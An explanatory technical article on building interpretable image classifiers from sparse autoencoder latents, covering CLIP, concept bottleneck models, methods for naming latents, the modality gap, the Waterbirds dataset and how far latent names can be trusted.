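# Interpretable image classifiers built and edited with sparse autoencoder concepts

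## What are a sparse dictionary and a concept bottleneck?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the internal activations of a larger network into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. When researchers train one on a network that processes images, many of the components respond to something a person can recognise, such as stripes, fog or a dog's nose. A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image on named concepts ("black wing", "hooked beak") and then chooses a class from those scores alone. Recent work combines the two by using the autoencoder's components as the classifier's concepts. A person could then read the reasons for a decision and switch off a bad one, provided that the components are named correctly and the classifier relies on the concepts those names describe. The approach is worth the effort only if switching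 off components repairs a classifier better than simpler methods do.

### From an image to a list of numbers

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the image's embedding. Images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so other programs can use the embedding instead of the pixels.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the design used for many of the encoders in this literature. The network cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14, or 196, patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the base-size model), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch. All 197 vectors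 then pass through a series of layers (12 in the base-size model). In each layer, a step called self-attention lets every vector take in information from the others. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image.

The vectors at any layer are the encoder's activations. A researcher can decompose either the single vector for the whole image or the 196 patch vectors. With patch vectors, the researcher can draw a component's strength over the image as a heat map. The map can be misleading, because self-attention has already mixed information between patches, so a patch's vector can carry information about other parts of the image.

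CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million images and their captions from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For each batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, training computes the cosine similarity between every image's vector and every caption's vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones.

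Because images and text end up in one space, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each caption into an embedding $t_k$. For an image with embedding $v$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid v) = \frac{\exp(s \cos(v, t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cos(v, t_j))}$$

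where $s$ is a scaling constant that CLIP learned in training. The class with the closest caption wins. The wording of the caption matters: the bare word "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and the phrase "a photo of a" alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

A linear probe, unlike a zero-shot classifier, is trained on labelled examples. The encoder stays fixed, and training fits a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class so that the correct class usually has the highest score $w_k \cdot v + b_k$. Zero-shot classification has nearly the same form, but uses caption embeddings in place of trained weights. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues measured 76.2% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP and 85.4% for a linear classifier on the same encoder. But average accuracy fell slightly on seven other image collections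 that differ from ImageNet in style or source. They asked whether the probe had learned cues that hold only in ImageNet, and left the question open. Inspecting the probe's weights does not settle this, because each weight multiplies one number in the embedding, and those numbers have no evident meaning.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each position in an activation vector is usually called a neuron. Some neurons respond to one thing, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. These contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler property that cats and cars share.

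The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that the features overlap. If that is correct, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and examining individual neurons will miss it.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels. Let $z$ be an activation vector with $n$ numbers. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, the autoencoder computes

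$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the autoencoder's encoder, which is separate from the image encoder that produced $z$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $a$ has $m$ entries, each the activation of one latent, and $m is normally much larger than $n$. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary vector $d_i$ of latent $i$, and all of these vectors together form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{z}$ is the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of $a_i d_i$ over all active latents.

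Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a constant that the researcher picks. Any activation increases the second term, so a latent stays at zero unless activating it reduces the first term by more.

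A toy case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take $z = (1.2,\ 2.1,\ 1.0)$, a dictionary of four vectors, and constants of zero. Suppose the encoder gives $(2,\ -0.4,\ 1,\ -0.3)$ before the ReLU. After it, only latent 1 (at 2) and latent 3 (at 1) remain. With $d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $d_3 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{z} = 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 2.2,\ 0.8)$$

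The squared error is $0^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$, and the activations sum to 3. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss is $0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08$. If latent 1 responds to feathers and latent 3 to water, the activations translate three unreadable numbers into "feathers at strength 2, water at strength 1".

Real dictionaries are far larger. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained one with 49,152 latents on CLIP's 768-number patch and class-token vectors. Some researchers replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Another variant, the Matryoshka autoencoder, arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to rebuild the activation as well as it can by itself. *CFM* (2026) applies a Matryoshka autoencoder to every patch vector in CLIP's last layer.

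Sparsity makes the reconstruction less accurate. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, varied $K$, the number of active latents, in a Matryoshka autoencoder on CLIP. The reconstruction accounted for 31.3% of the variance in the activations with one active latent and 74.9% with 50. Even with 50, a classifier that receives only the latents cannot use the remaining variance, about a quarter of the total.

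Latents are easier to interpret than neurons. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, as judged by a separate image encoder. In each CLIP layer they examined, the best original neuron scored 0.01 and the best latent scored at least 0.57, even in dictionaries no wider than the layer. Wider dictionaries have an advantage in this comparison because they have more units to pick from, but at equal width about 90% of the latents in the last layer also scored above the original neurons. To check the score, they showed people the top images for two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79% of the time. When the two units' scores were close, agreement was 55.7%, barely better than chance.

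The loss has no term for concepts, though, and sparsity does not guarantee that a latent matches anything a person would recognise, as Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discover-then-Name*. The latents also come without names, and a dictionary can hold more than 100,000 of them. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) calls labelling that many by hand infeasible.

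### The concept bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models use concepts that people have named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote the classifier as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns those scores into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Because $f$ receives only the scores, the image can affect the prediction only through them.

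They tested the design on knee x-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs. They also tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On CUB, the standard network misidentified the species in 17.5% of photographs. The error rate was 19.9% for a bottleneck model that learned $g$ and $f$ together, and about 24% for models that learned them separately.

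The bottleneck lets people correct the model's concept scores. If the model scores an x-ray high on bone spurs and a radiologist sees none, the radiologist can correct the score and $f$ will recompute the grade. Replacing just two concept scores with their true values cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in one model, trained with much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts, correcting the scores made predictions slightly worse. A score named after a concept can encode something other than that concept, a problem known as leakage.

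The practical obstacle was that someone had to label the training images with concepts, which is slow and, in medicine, takes experts. Later versions replaced this annotation with a list of concepts for each class, written by a language model, and used CLIP to score each image against the list. But a list written in advance may name things the encoder cannot detect, and Rao and colleagues note that some entries are not visual at all. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds that such lists usually take no account of the training images or the encoder, and so can miss the differences that matter in a particular dataset. Koh and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem, in which a network does not represent a concept in an accessible form even though the concept is relevant to its task. When they fitted linear probes for the bird attributes to a standard network trained only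 on species, the probes were wrong on 9.3% of the attribute labels, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to fill this gap. Researchers extract the concepts the encoder already represents and then name them, instead of writing a list of concepts and hoping the encoder can detect them. *Discover-then-Name* takes its title from this order.

### Spurious correlations and the Waterbirds dataset

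Readable concepts can help reveal when a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. For example, gulls often appear in front of the sea, so a classifier can classify many gull images correctly by detecting the sea.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to measure this. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs, labelled each as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a picture of water or land. Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training images 95% of each bird type appears on its matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each group:

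| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test images, each bird type appears equally often on the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure, but worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, reveals it. The standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% on average (weighting the groups by their share of the training data) and 60.0% on its worst group.

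They also tried a remedy that doesn't use concepts, group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With early stopping, it reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy and 93.2% average accuracy. The method requires a background label for every training image, which is often unrealistic. It is still a useful comparison for concept-based edits, because anyone who can recognise a latent as "water" and decide to remove it also knows something about the cue.

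Concept bottlenecks may offer some protection against relying on image backgrounds. Koh and colleagues made a dataset in which each bird species had its own type of background in training and a different one at test time. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2%. They attributed the difference to species with different backgrounds sharing concepts such as black wings, which weakens the tie between any one concept and any one background. They warned against expecting this benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts. A dictionary learned from an encoder may well include latents for water and forest, which a classifier could use to predict species.

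### What researchers do with the latents

The latents can replace the hand-written concepts in a concept bottleneck, where a linear classifier learns which latents count toward each class.

The same latents can help to correct a classifier. If a latent for water pushes images towards "waterbird", a researcher can delete its weight in the classifier or change the activations earlier, inside the image encoder. Stevens and colleagues change the activations. They record the reconstruction error $z - \hat{z}$, change the chosen latent, decode, and add the error back so that the edit doesn't discard what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In the toy example above, setting latent 3 to zero (an ablation) gives $(1.2,\ 1.5,\ 0.2)$, the original vector minus that latent's contribution.

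The remaining use is to study adaptation, which means changing a pretrained model for a new task. Some methods improve CLIP's accuracy on a new task by adding a few trained input vectors while keeping its weights fixed. Lim and colleagues compare the active latents before and after such a change to find out whether the adapted model detects new concepts or connects its existing concepts to different classes.

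## How are dictionary latents given names?

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers automate the naming of latents. For CLIP, the method that takes the least compute compares each latent's dictionary vector with the text embeddings of ordinary words. Other methods instead use the images that activate the latent.

### Matching a dictionary vector to a word

Rao and colleagues trained their main autoencoder on the output embeddings of a CLIP image encoder, using images from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers and the dictionary has 8,192 vectors. Naming then takes three steps:

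1. Take a vocabulary $V$ of the 20,000 most frequent English words.
2. Run every word $v$ through CLIP's text encoder to get its embedding $T(v)$.
3. Compare the dictionary vector $d_i$ of each latent with every word embedding, and give the latent the word with the highest cosine similarity.

In symbols,

$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos(d_i, T(v))$$

The paper writes this formula with "arg min", which would pick the least similar word. This is a mistake, since the text describes picking the word with the closest embedding and the highest similarity.

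For example, the first vector in the previous section's toy dictionary was $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. If the text encoder places "feather" at $(0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ and "water" at $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, their cosine similarities with this vector are 0.96 and 0.48, so the latent gets the name "feather".

A dictionary vector learned from images can point towards a word because CLIP is trained to place images near their captions. If only one latent is active for an image, the autoencoder rebuilds the image's embedding from that latent's dictionary vector alone, so the vector represents an image that contains only that concept. The nearest word should therefore be one that belongs in that image's caption. Rao and colleagues were still surprised by how well this worked.

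Naming latents by comparing dictionary vectors with word embeddings requires both to lie in the same space. CLIP's image and text encoders share only their final output space. In the base-size vision transformer, the vectors inside the network have 768 dimensions and the shared output embedding has 512, so the cosine similarity between a dictionary vector from an inner layer and a word embedding is undefined. An encoder trained without captions has no matching text encoder.

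The rule also uses no images. It names a latent based on its dictionary vector, while the autoencoder's separate encoder weights determine when the latent is active. The two usually correspond, but if they don't, the name may not fit the images that activate the latent.

### What people made of the names

The published examples are convincing. For instance, the latent named "asleep" responds to sleeping animals of different species. Because Rao and colleagues picked their examples from latents whose dictionary vectors lie close to a word, they also ran a user study on a wider sample.

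They sorted the 8,192 latents by the similarity between each latent's dictionary vector and its assigned word, then randomly chose five from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they chose nine of CLIP's original neurons, also from high, middle and low ranges, and named them with CLIP-Dissect, an older method described below. For each unit, participants saw the assigned word and a grid of 12 images, made up of the four that most activated the unit in each of three image collections. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it. The survey was internal and received 22 responses.

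Participants found the latents much more consistent than the neurons, and generally rated their names as more accurate. Both latents and neurons were less consistent when they were less similar to their assigned words. The latents with the lowest similarity, about a quarter of the dictionary, did poorly, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that some of them match no recognisable concept. Some other latents had a clear common theme but were assigned the wrong word.

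Fifteen latents are too few to estimate what share of the names is right. The latents and neurons were also named by different methods, so comparing their name accuracy doesn't separate the effect of the naming method from the effect of the type of unit. Since participants saw the word next to the images, a plausible word may have helped them find a theme. The link between similarity and quality is still useful, because anyone can compute the similarity for every latent without asking people.

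A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs in which people have marked 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the vocabulary, discarded latents that were not close to any attribute, and merged latents that received the same name, taking the strongest activation among them. They then used separate images to set a threshold for each attribute, so that each test image had a list of predicted attributes. The score was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly predicted attributes by the number that appear in either the predicted or the true list.

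The named latents scored 18.3 out of 100. A baseline that skips the autoencoder and thresholds the similarity between CLIP's image embedding and each attribute's text embedding scored 22.0. If an image had 10 true attributes and each method predicted 10, these scores would mean about three correct predictions for the latents and between three and four for the baseline. Rao and colleagues point out that their autoencoder had not been trained for this dataset, and that an earlier concept method scored 15.7 in a similar test. Even so, anyone who already knows which attributes they want does better here by using CLIP directly, so the argument for named latents has to be that they can find concepts nobody thought to list.

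### What the vocabulary leaves out

The rule always returns a word, even if the right one is missing from the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues tested this with pairs of latents that had received the same name. Two latents named "bridge" responded to different kinds of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent received the more precise name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the rule named the latents "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge. Similarly, two latents named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a larger vocabulary, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a smaller one.

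A reader who saw only the name "prague" would think that the encoder had recognised a city. The association is real, since captions mentioning Prague often accompany pictures of its bridge, but the name misdescribes what the latent detects. A coherent latent can therefore have an odd name. In one of Rao and colleagues' classifiers, a latent named "clic" counted towards "landbird".

Longer phrases help only if the dictionary has latents that match them. Rao and colleagues found no latents for fine details such as the body parts of birds, which they attribute to the size and content of CC3M. They also found that CLIP's associations carry over into the latents. For example, the latent named "plane" was active for a picture of an airport terminal. Changing the vocabulary would not fix this, because the latent seems to respond to airports as well as aeroplanes.

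### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP places a picture of a dog and the word "dog" some distance apart in its output space, though naming by cosine similarity assumes they nearly coincide. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP and similar models keep images and texts in separate regions, and called the separation the modality gap. (A modality is a type of input, here image or text.) They traced the gap to the encoders, which confine their outputs to two separate narrow cones even before training, and to training itself, which preserves a distance between the cones. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) surveys other proposed causes: the training loss, mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that leave out much of what the image shows. It also notes that attempts to narrow the gap after training have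 sometimes made the model perform worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in models of this type.

How much this matters for names depends on the form of the gap. Write each word embedding as $T(v) = m + u_v$, where $m$ is the average over all words and $u_v$ is what is particular to the word $v$. If $d_i$ and $T(v)$ both have length 1, then

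$$\cos(d_i, T(v)) = d_i \cdot m + d_i \cdot u_v$$

The first term is the same for every word, so it cannot change which word has the highest similarity to a latent. If the gap between images and texts were only a constant shift, each latent would therefore keep its name. The shift would still change the highest similarity by a different amount for each latent, making similarities harder to compare between latents.

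A difference that varies from concept to concept is more serious, and Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report one in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. For each of four models, including CLIP, they trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, then paired latents from the two that tended to be active for the same image and its caption. Pairs that were active together more consistently had more similar dictionary vectors, but even in the best-matched pairs the two vectors pointed in different directions. In CLIP, the image and text latents for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and those for policeman had 0.50.

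A similarity of 0.58 can still be the highest among 20,000 words, so this mismatch does not by itself make a name wrong. But it does make a neighbouring word more likely to score higher than the correct one.

Some researchers train a single autoencoder on images and texts together, which raises another difficulty. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, did this for CLIP and three other models, using photographs and their captions. They gave each latent a modality score:

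$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{mean activation on images}}{\text{mean activation on images} + \text{mean activation on texts}}$$

A score of 1 means the latent responds only to images, 0 only to text, and 0.5 to both equally. Most latents scored near 0 or near 1, and these accounted for almost all of the total activation. The latents that matter most for reconstructing an embedding are therefore almost never shared between images and text.

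Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each dictionary vector as a simple classifier, checking how well an embedding's position along it separates images from texts. Yet for many latents, especially in CLIP, the accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, so their vectors have almost nothing to do with modality. These latents can still activate mostly for one modality because of the step that enforces sparsity, here a variant of TopK, which keeps only the highest scores. If images consistently score slightly higher than captions on some latent, this step keeps it for images and drops it for captions, even though its vector is nearly neutral.

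This is fairly encouraging for naming, because the cosine rule uses a latent's vector and ignores its activations. A latent that never responds to text can therefore still have a direction that matches a word. But many of the most heavily used latents did separate images from text well, and comparing those latents with words is less reliable.

Researchers disagree about whether to force the latents to be shared. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, regard the split as partly a side effect of training for reconstruction alone. They proved that whenever a fully split dictionary can represent a set of matched pairs, another dictionary exists in which every pair shares active latents. The proof adds one vector per pair, so it establishes that such a dictionary is possible without giving a practical one. To obtain one,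 they train on matched pairs with an extra penalty,

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activations of latent $i$ for the image and for its caption. If the image activates one latent at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the same latent, it is about 1.41. Together with random masking during training, the penalty produced more shared latents and fewer that were never active.

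Lee and colleagues object that if the image and text directions for a concept differ, one shared vector cannot fit both, and the reconstruction suffers. They keep separate dictionaries and match the latents afterwards. Rao and colleagues avoid choosing between shared and separate dictionaries by training on images alone, so their dictionary has no latents reserved for captions. The mismatch in direction still affects their method, because they compare image vectors with word embeddings.

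### Rejecting weak names

Since the rule names every latent, however poor the match, a user may want to discard the weak names. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted the same cosine rule for a Matryoshka autoencoder with 6,144 latents, trained on CLIP image embeddings. Their vocabulary consisted of the most frequent single words in a large collection of web captions. They accepted a name only if it met three conditions:

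- The cosine similarity is above 0.42.
- The best similarity is more than twice the second best.
- Each latent keeps only one word, the one with the highest similarity.

In the two versions of the autoencoder, 140 and 125 latents passed, or about 2% of the dictionary. One of them, named "smile", had a similarity of 0.59, and the images and captions that activated it most were about smiling. Without the requirement of a clear winner, 237 and 195 latents would have passed. A larger dictionary of 24,576 latents did not help, as the better of its two versions had 121 accepted names.

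Some of the 98% of latents that fail may still be meaningful. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that their word list contains many near-duplicates, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good latent for blue could fail because two of its names score almost equally. The list also contains many words with no visual meaning.

The threshold of 0.42 also doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Before training, Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts, which removes the constant part of the gap between them. The autoencoder also learns its own constant, and the similarities depend heavily on whether it is subtracted too. When they subtracted it from the word embeddings, the best similarities fell to about 0.15 to 0.2, although over 95% of the words kept the same best-matching latent. They chose not to subtract it because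 manual checks suggested that the lower values understated good matches.

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tested how people judge cosine-assigned names as descriptions of individual images. They compared the Matryoshka autoencoder with their own method, CEDAR, which rotates the embedding space so that a few coordinates carry most of the information about each image. In one study, 22 people saw eight images, each with three names from either method, and ticked every name that seemed relevant. In most cases they ticked at most one of the autoencoder's three names, and they ticked more of CEDAR's. For a photograph of a dog, the autoencoder's names included "marley" and "petrol". In a second study, 23 people compared whole lists of names, and the results also favoured CEDAR.

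CEDAR also assigns names by highest cosine similarity, so its advantage must come from the directions it finds. A better naming rule alone might not have fixed the autoencoder's descriptions. However, the studies are small and come from CEDAR's developers.

A name also belongs to one trained dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point and measured how well the dictionary vectors matched between runs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.16 for all 4,096 latents but 0.92 for the 512 most active ones in each run. The less stable latents include some for rare but recognisable concepts, such as yaks. Names for these latents may be useless after retraining.

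### Names from activation patterns

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method that works for any image network because it doesn't use the unit's direction. It needs a set of probe images, a list of words and a CLIP model. CLIP scores every probe image against every word, and the researcher records how strongly the unit responds to each image. The unit's name is the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's responses.

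An invented example with four probe images shows the comparison:

| Probe image | Latent's activation | CLIP score for "bridge" | CLIP score for "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge over a river | 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Bridge over a road | 4 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| River in a forest | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| City street | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The latent's activations have a correlation of 0.997 with the scores for "bridge" and 0.02 with those for "river", so its name is "bridge". Implementations can use other similarity measures. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to sparse autoencoder latents, uses soft-WPMI. This measure favours words that fit the latent's most activating images better than they fit images in general.

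The method compares one list of numbers per latent with one list per word, so the latent could come from an inner layer of CLIP or from an encoder trained without captions. The gap between image and text embeddings also matters less, because CLIP only has to rank images correctly for a given word. The name depends on what activates the latent, which is information the cosine rule does not use.

The choice of probe images matters instead. If the second and third images were missing from the table, "bridge" and "river" would fit the latent equally well. Probe images like the Waterbirds training set would cause the same problem, because a latent for waterbirds and a latent for water would have nearly the same pattern. Telling a spurious cue from the object it accompanies requires probe images that show one without the other. The method still picks from a fixed list, so a missing word causes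 the same trouble as before.

### Names from a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can write a name in its own words. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name latents from image classifiers that had no text encoder. For each latent, they showed it 10 images that strongly activated the latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and 10 that did not activate it. Half of the inactive images were random, and the other half were those most similar to the active ones, which forced the model to look for finer distinctions. For example, if all the active images show birds on branches, inactive images of other birds on branches rule out "bird" and "branch" as names.

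They told GPT-4.1 not to use class names, and repeated the request if it did. Without this rule, a latent might be named "pelican", and explaining that the classifier chose "pelican" because of the concept "pelican" would be uninformative. Finally, they merged latents whose names meant almost the same thing. The resulting names can be far more specific than single common words; one concept for skin lesions was "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests".

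Naming took 10 to 20 seconds and cost about $0.02 per concept, or about $53 for the 2,648 concepts in their ImageNet model. At the same price, naming all 8,192 latents in the dictionary of Rao and colleagues would cost about $160. The cosine rule costs almost nothing because it needs only a table of similarities, but for most projects the price of a language model is no longer a serious obstacle.

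Running an open model locally can take more time. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* describes using LLaVA-72B to name latents inside a smaller model that answers questions about images. The full process, including evaluating the names, took about 30 hours for 5,000 latents on two high-end graphics processors. At that rate, the whole dictionary of 131,072 latents would take more than a month.

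The way images are presented affects the names. An earlier version of that pipeline blacked out every patch that did not activate the latent, to keep the language model from describing something irrelevant, but this can remove the context needed to recognise what is left. The newer version kept the mask but added the question and answer that accompanied each image. Its names fitted their images better, with CLIP ranking the assigned name first for 45% of the latents, up from 15%. But it gave only 602 latents a name with visual content, compared with 1,391 before, so part of the gain may come from leaving out difficult latents. Highlighting also caused problems for De Santis and colleagues. Some latents in their skin-lesion model received names about skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 treated slight artefacts that the highlighting had introduced around the lesion as meaningful.

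They treat each name as a hypothesis about the latent, so they don't pass the latents' activations to the classifier. Instead, they pay another $0.14 per concept for GPT-4.1 to label images, and they train new concept detectors on those images.

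## How far can the names be trusted?

A latent's name can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Calling a latent "umbrella" could mean that the images that activate it show umbrellas, that most images of umbrellas activate it, or that changing it changes the umbrella. The grids of top images that researchers usually publish are evidence only about the first meaning, and only for the strongest activations.

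### Precision, recall and causal effect

Two fractions measure how well a latent's activity matches a concept:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all active images}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all images that show the concept}}$$

Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

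In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 photographs, 500 show an umbrella. Two latents are named "umbrella", and the 12 images that activate each one most strongly all show an umbrella.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Active images | 60 | 2,000 |
| Active images with an umbrella | 54 | 450 |
| Precision | 90% | 22.5% |
| Recall | 10.8% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Latent A might respond only to open beach umbrellas, and latent B to rainy streets. Their top images would look equally convincing as examples of umbrellas, but ablating latent A would leave 446 of the 500 umbrella photographs unchanged, while ablating latent B would alter 1,550 photographs without an umbrella.

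Even high precision and recall would not establish a causal link between a latent and the concept it is named after. If umbrellas and rain almost always appeared together, a latent for rain would score well under the name "umbrella". To test for a causal link, researchers can edit the umbrella out of a photograph and see whether the latent's activation falls, or lower the latent's activation inside the encoder and see whether the effect resembles that of removing the umbrella.

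### Comparing latents with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured precision and recall on images that people had labelled with the 312 bird attributes in CUB and the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on whole-image vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. For each attribute, they found the latent whose active images matched the labels with the highest F1.

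This search favours the dictionary because it uses the human labels to pick the best latent. No naming method that gives the attribute's name to a single latent could reach a higher F1 on the same images. Yet all the autoencoders trained on CLIP vectors scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors with the attribute labels. The encoder therefore represents more about these attributes than individual latents recover.

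One reason the names can be unreliable is feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. For "striped belly", one latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies. A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive for some cases because a more specialised latent covers them. For example, a "dog" latent might not activate on poodles. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) refers to this kind of fragmentation in its title.

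To allow for splitting, Klotz and colleagues also matched each attribute to a small group of latents. Their procedure picks the latent that best fits the labelled images, sets aside the images it covers, and picks another for those that remain. The group counts as active if any member is active. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 latents in one dictionary, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten.

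Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead combined latents by requiring all of them to be active at once. This can only lower recall, but it removes images that activate some of the latents for unrelated reasons. They tested ten ImageNet classes with vectors from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. For tench, a kind of fish, the best-matching latent in one dictionary had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. However, across these ten classes and five categories of text, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single latent in a TopK autoencoder.

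Zhang and colleagues also found that the latents that best match a concept can be better described by a different one. On artificial data with overlapping concepts, they found the best group of latents for each concept, then checked which concept best described that group. For broad concepts, whose latents were also active for every instance of some other concept, a different concept fit best at least 80% of the time. For the narrower concepts inside them, this happened less than 5% of the time. A latent chosen as the best available match for "water" may therefore need a different name.

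In the examples Klotz and colleagues illustrated, the top four images for "giraffe" were right in every configuration. The top four images for the latent matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but only two clearly contained a ball. Latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts. The human labels contained mistakes too. One bird with a visibly striped breast lacked the "striped" label, which lowers the score of a latent that correctly detects stripes.

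### Predicting activations from a description

Fixed labels can only be used to test names for concepts that someone has annotated. An alternative is to give someone a latent's description and ask them to predict which new images will activate it. If the description is good, their predictions should be accurate.

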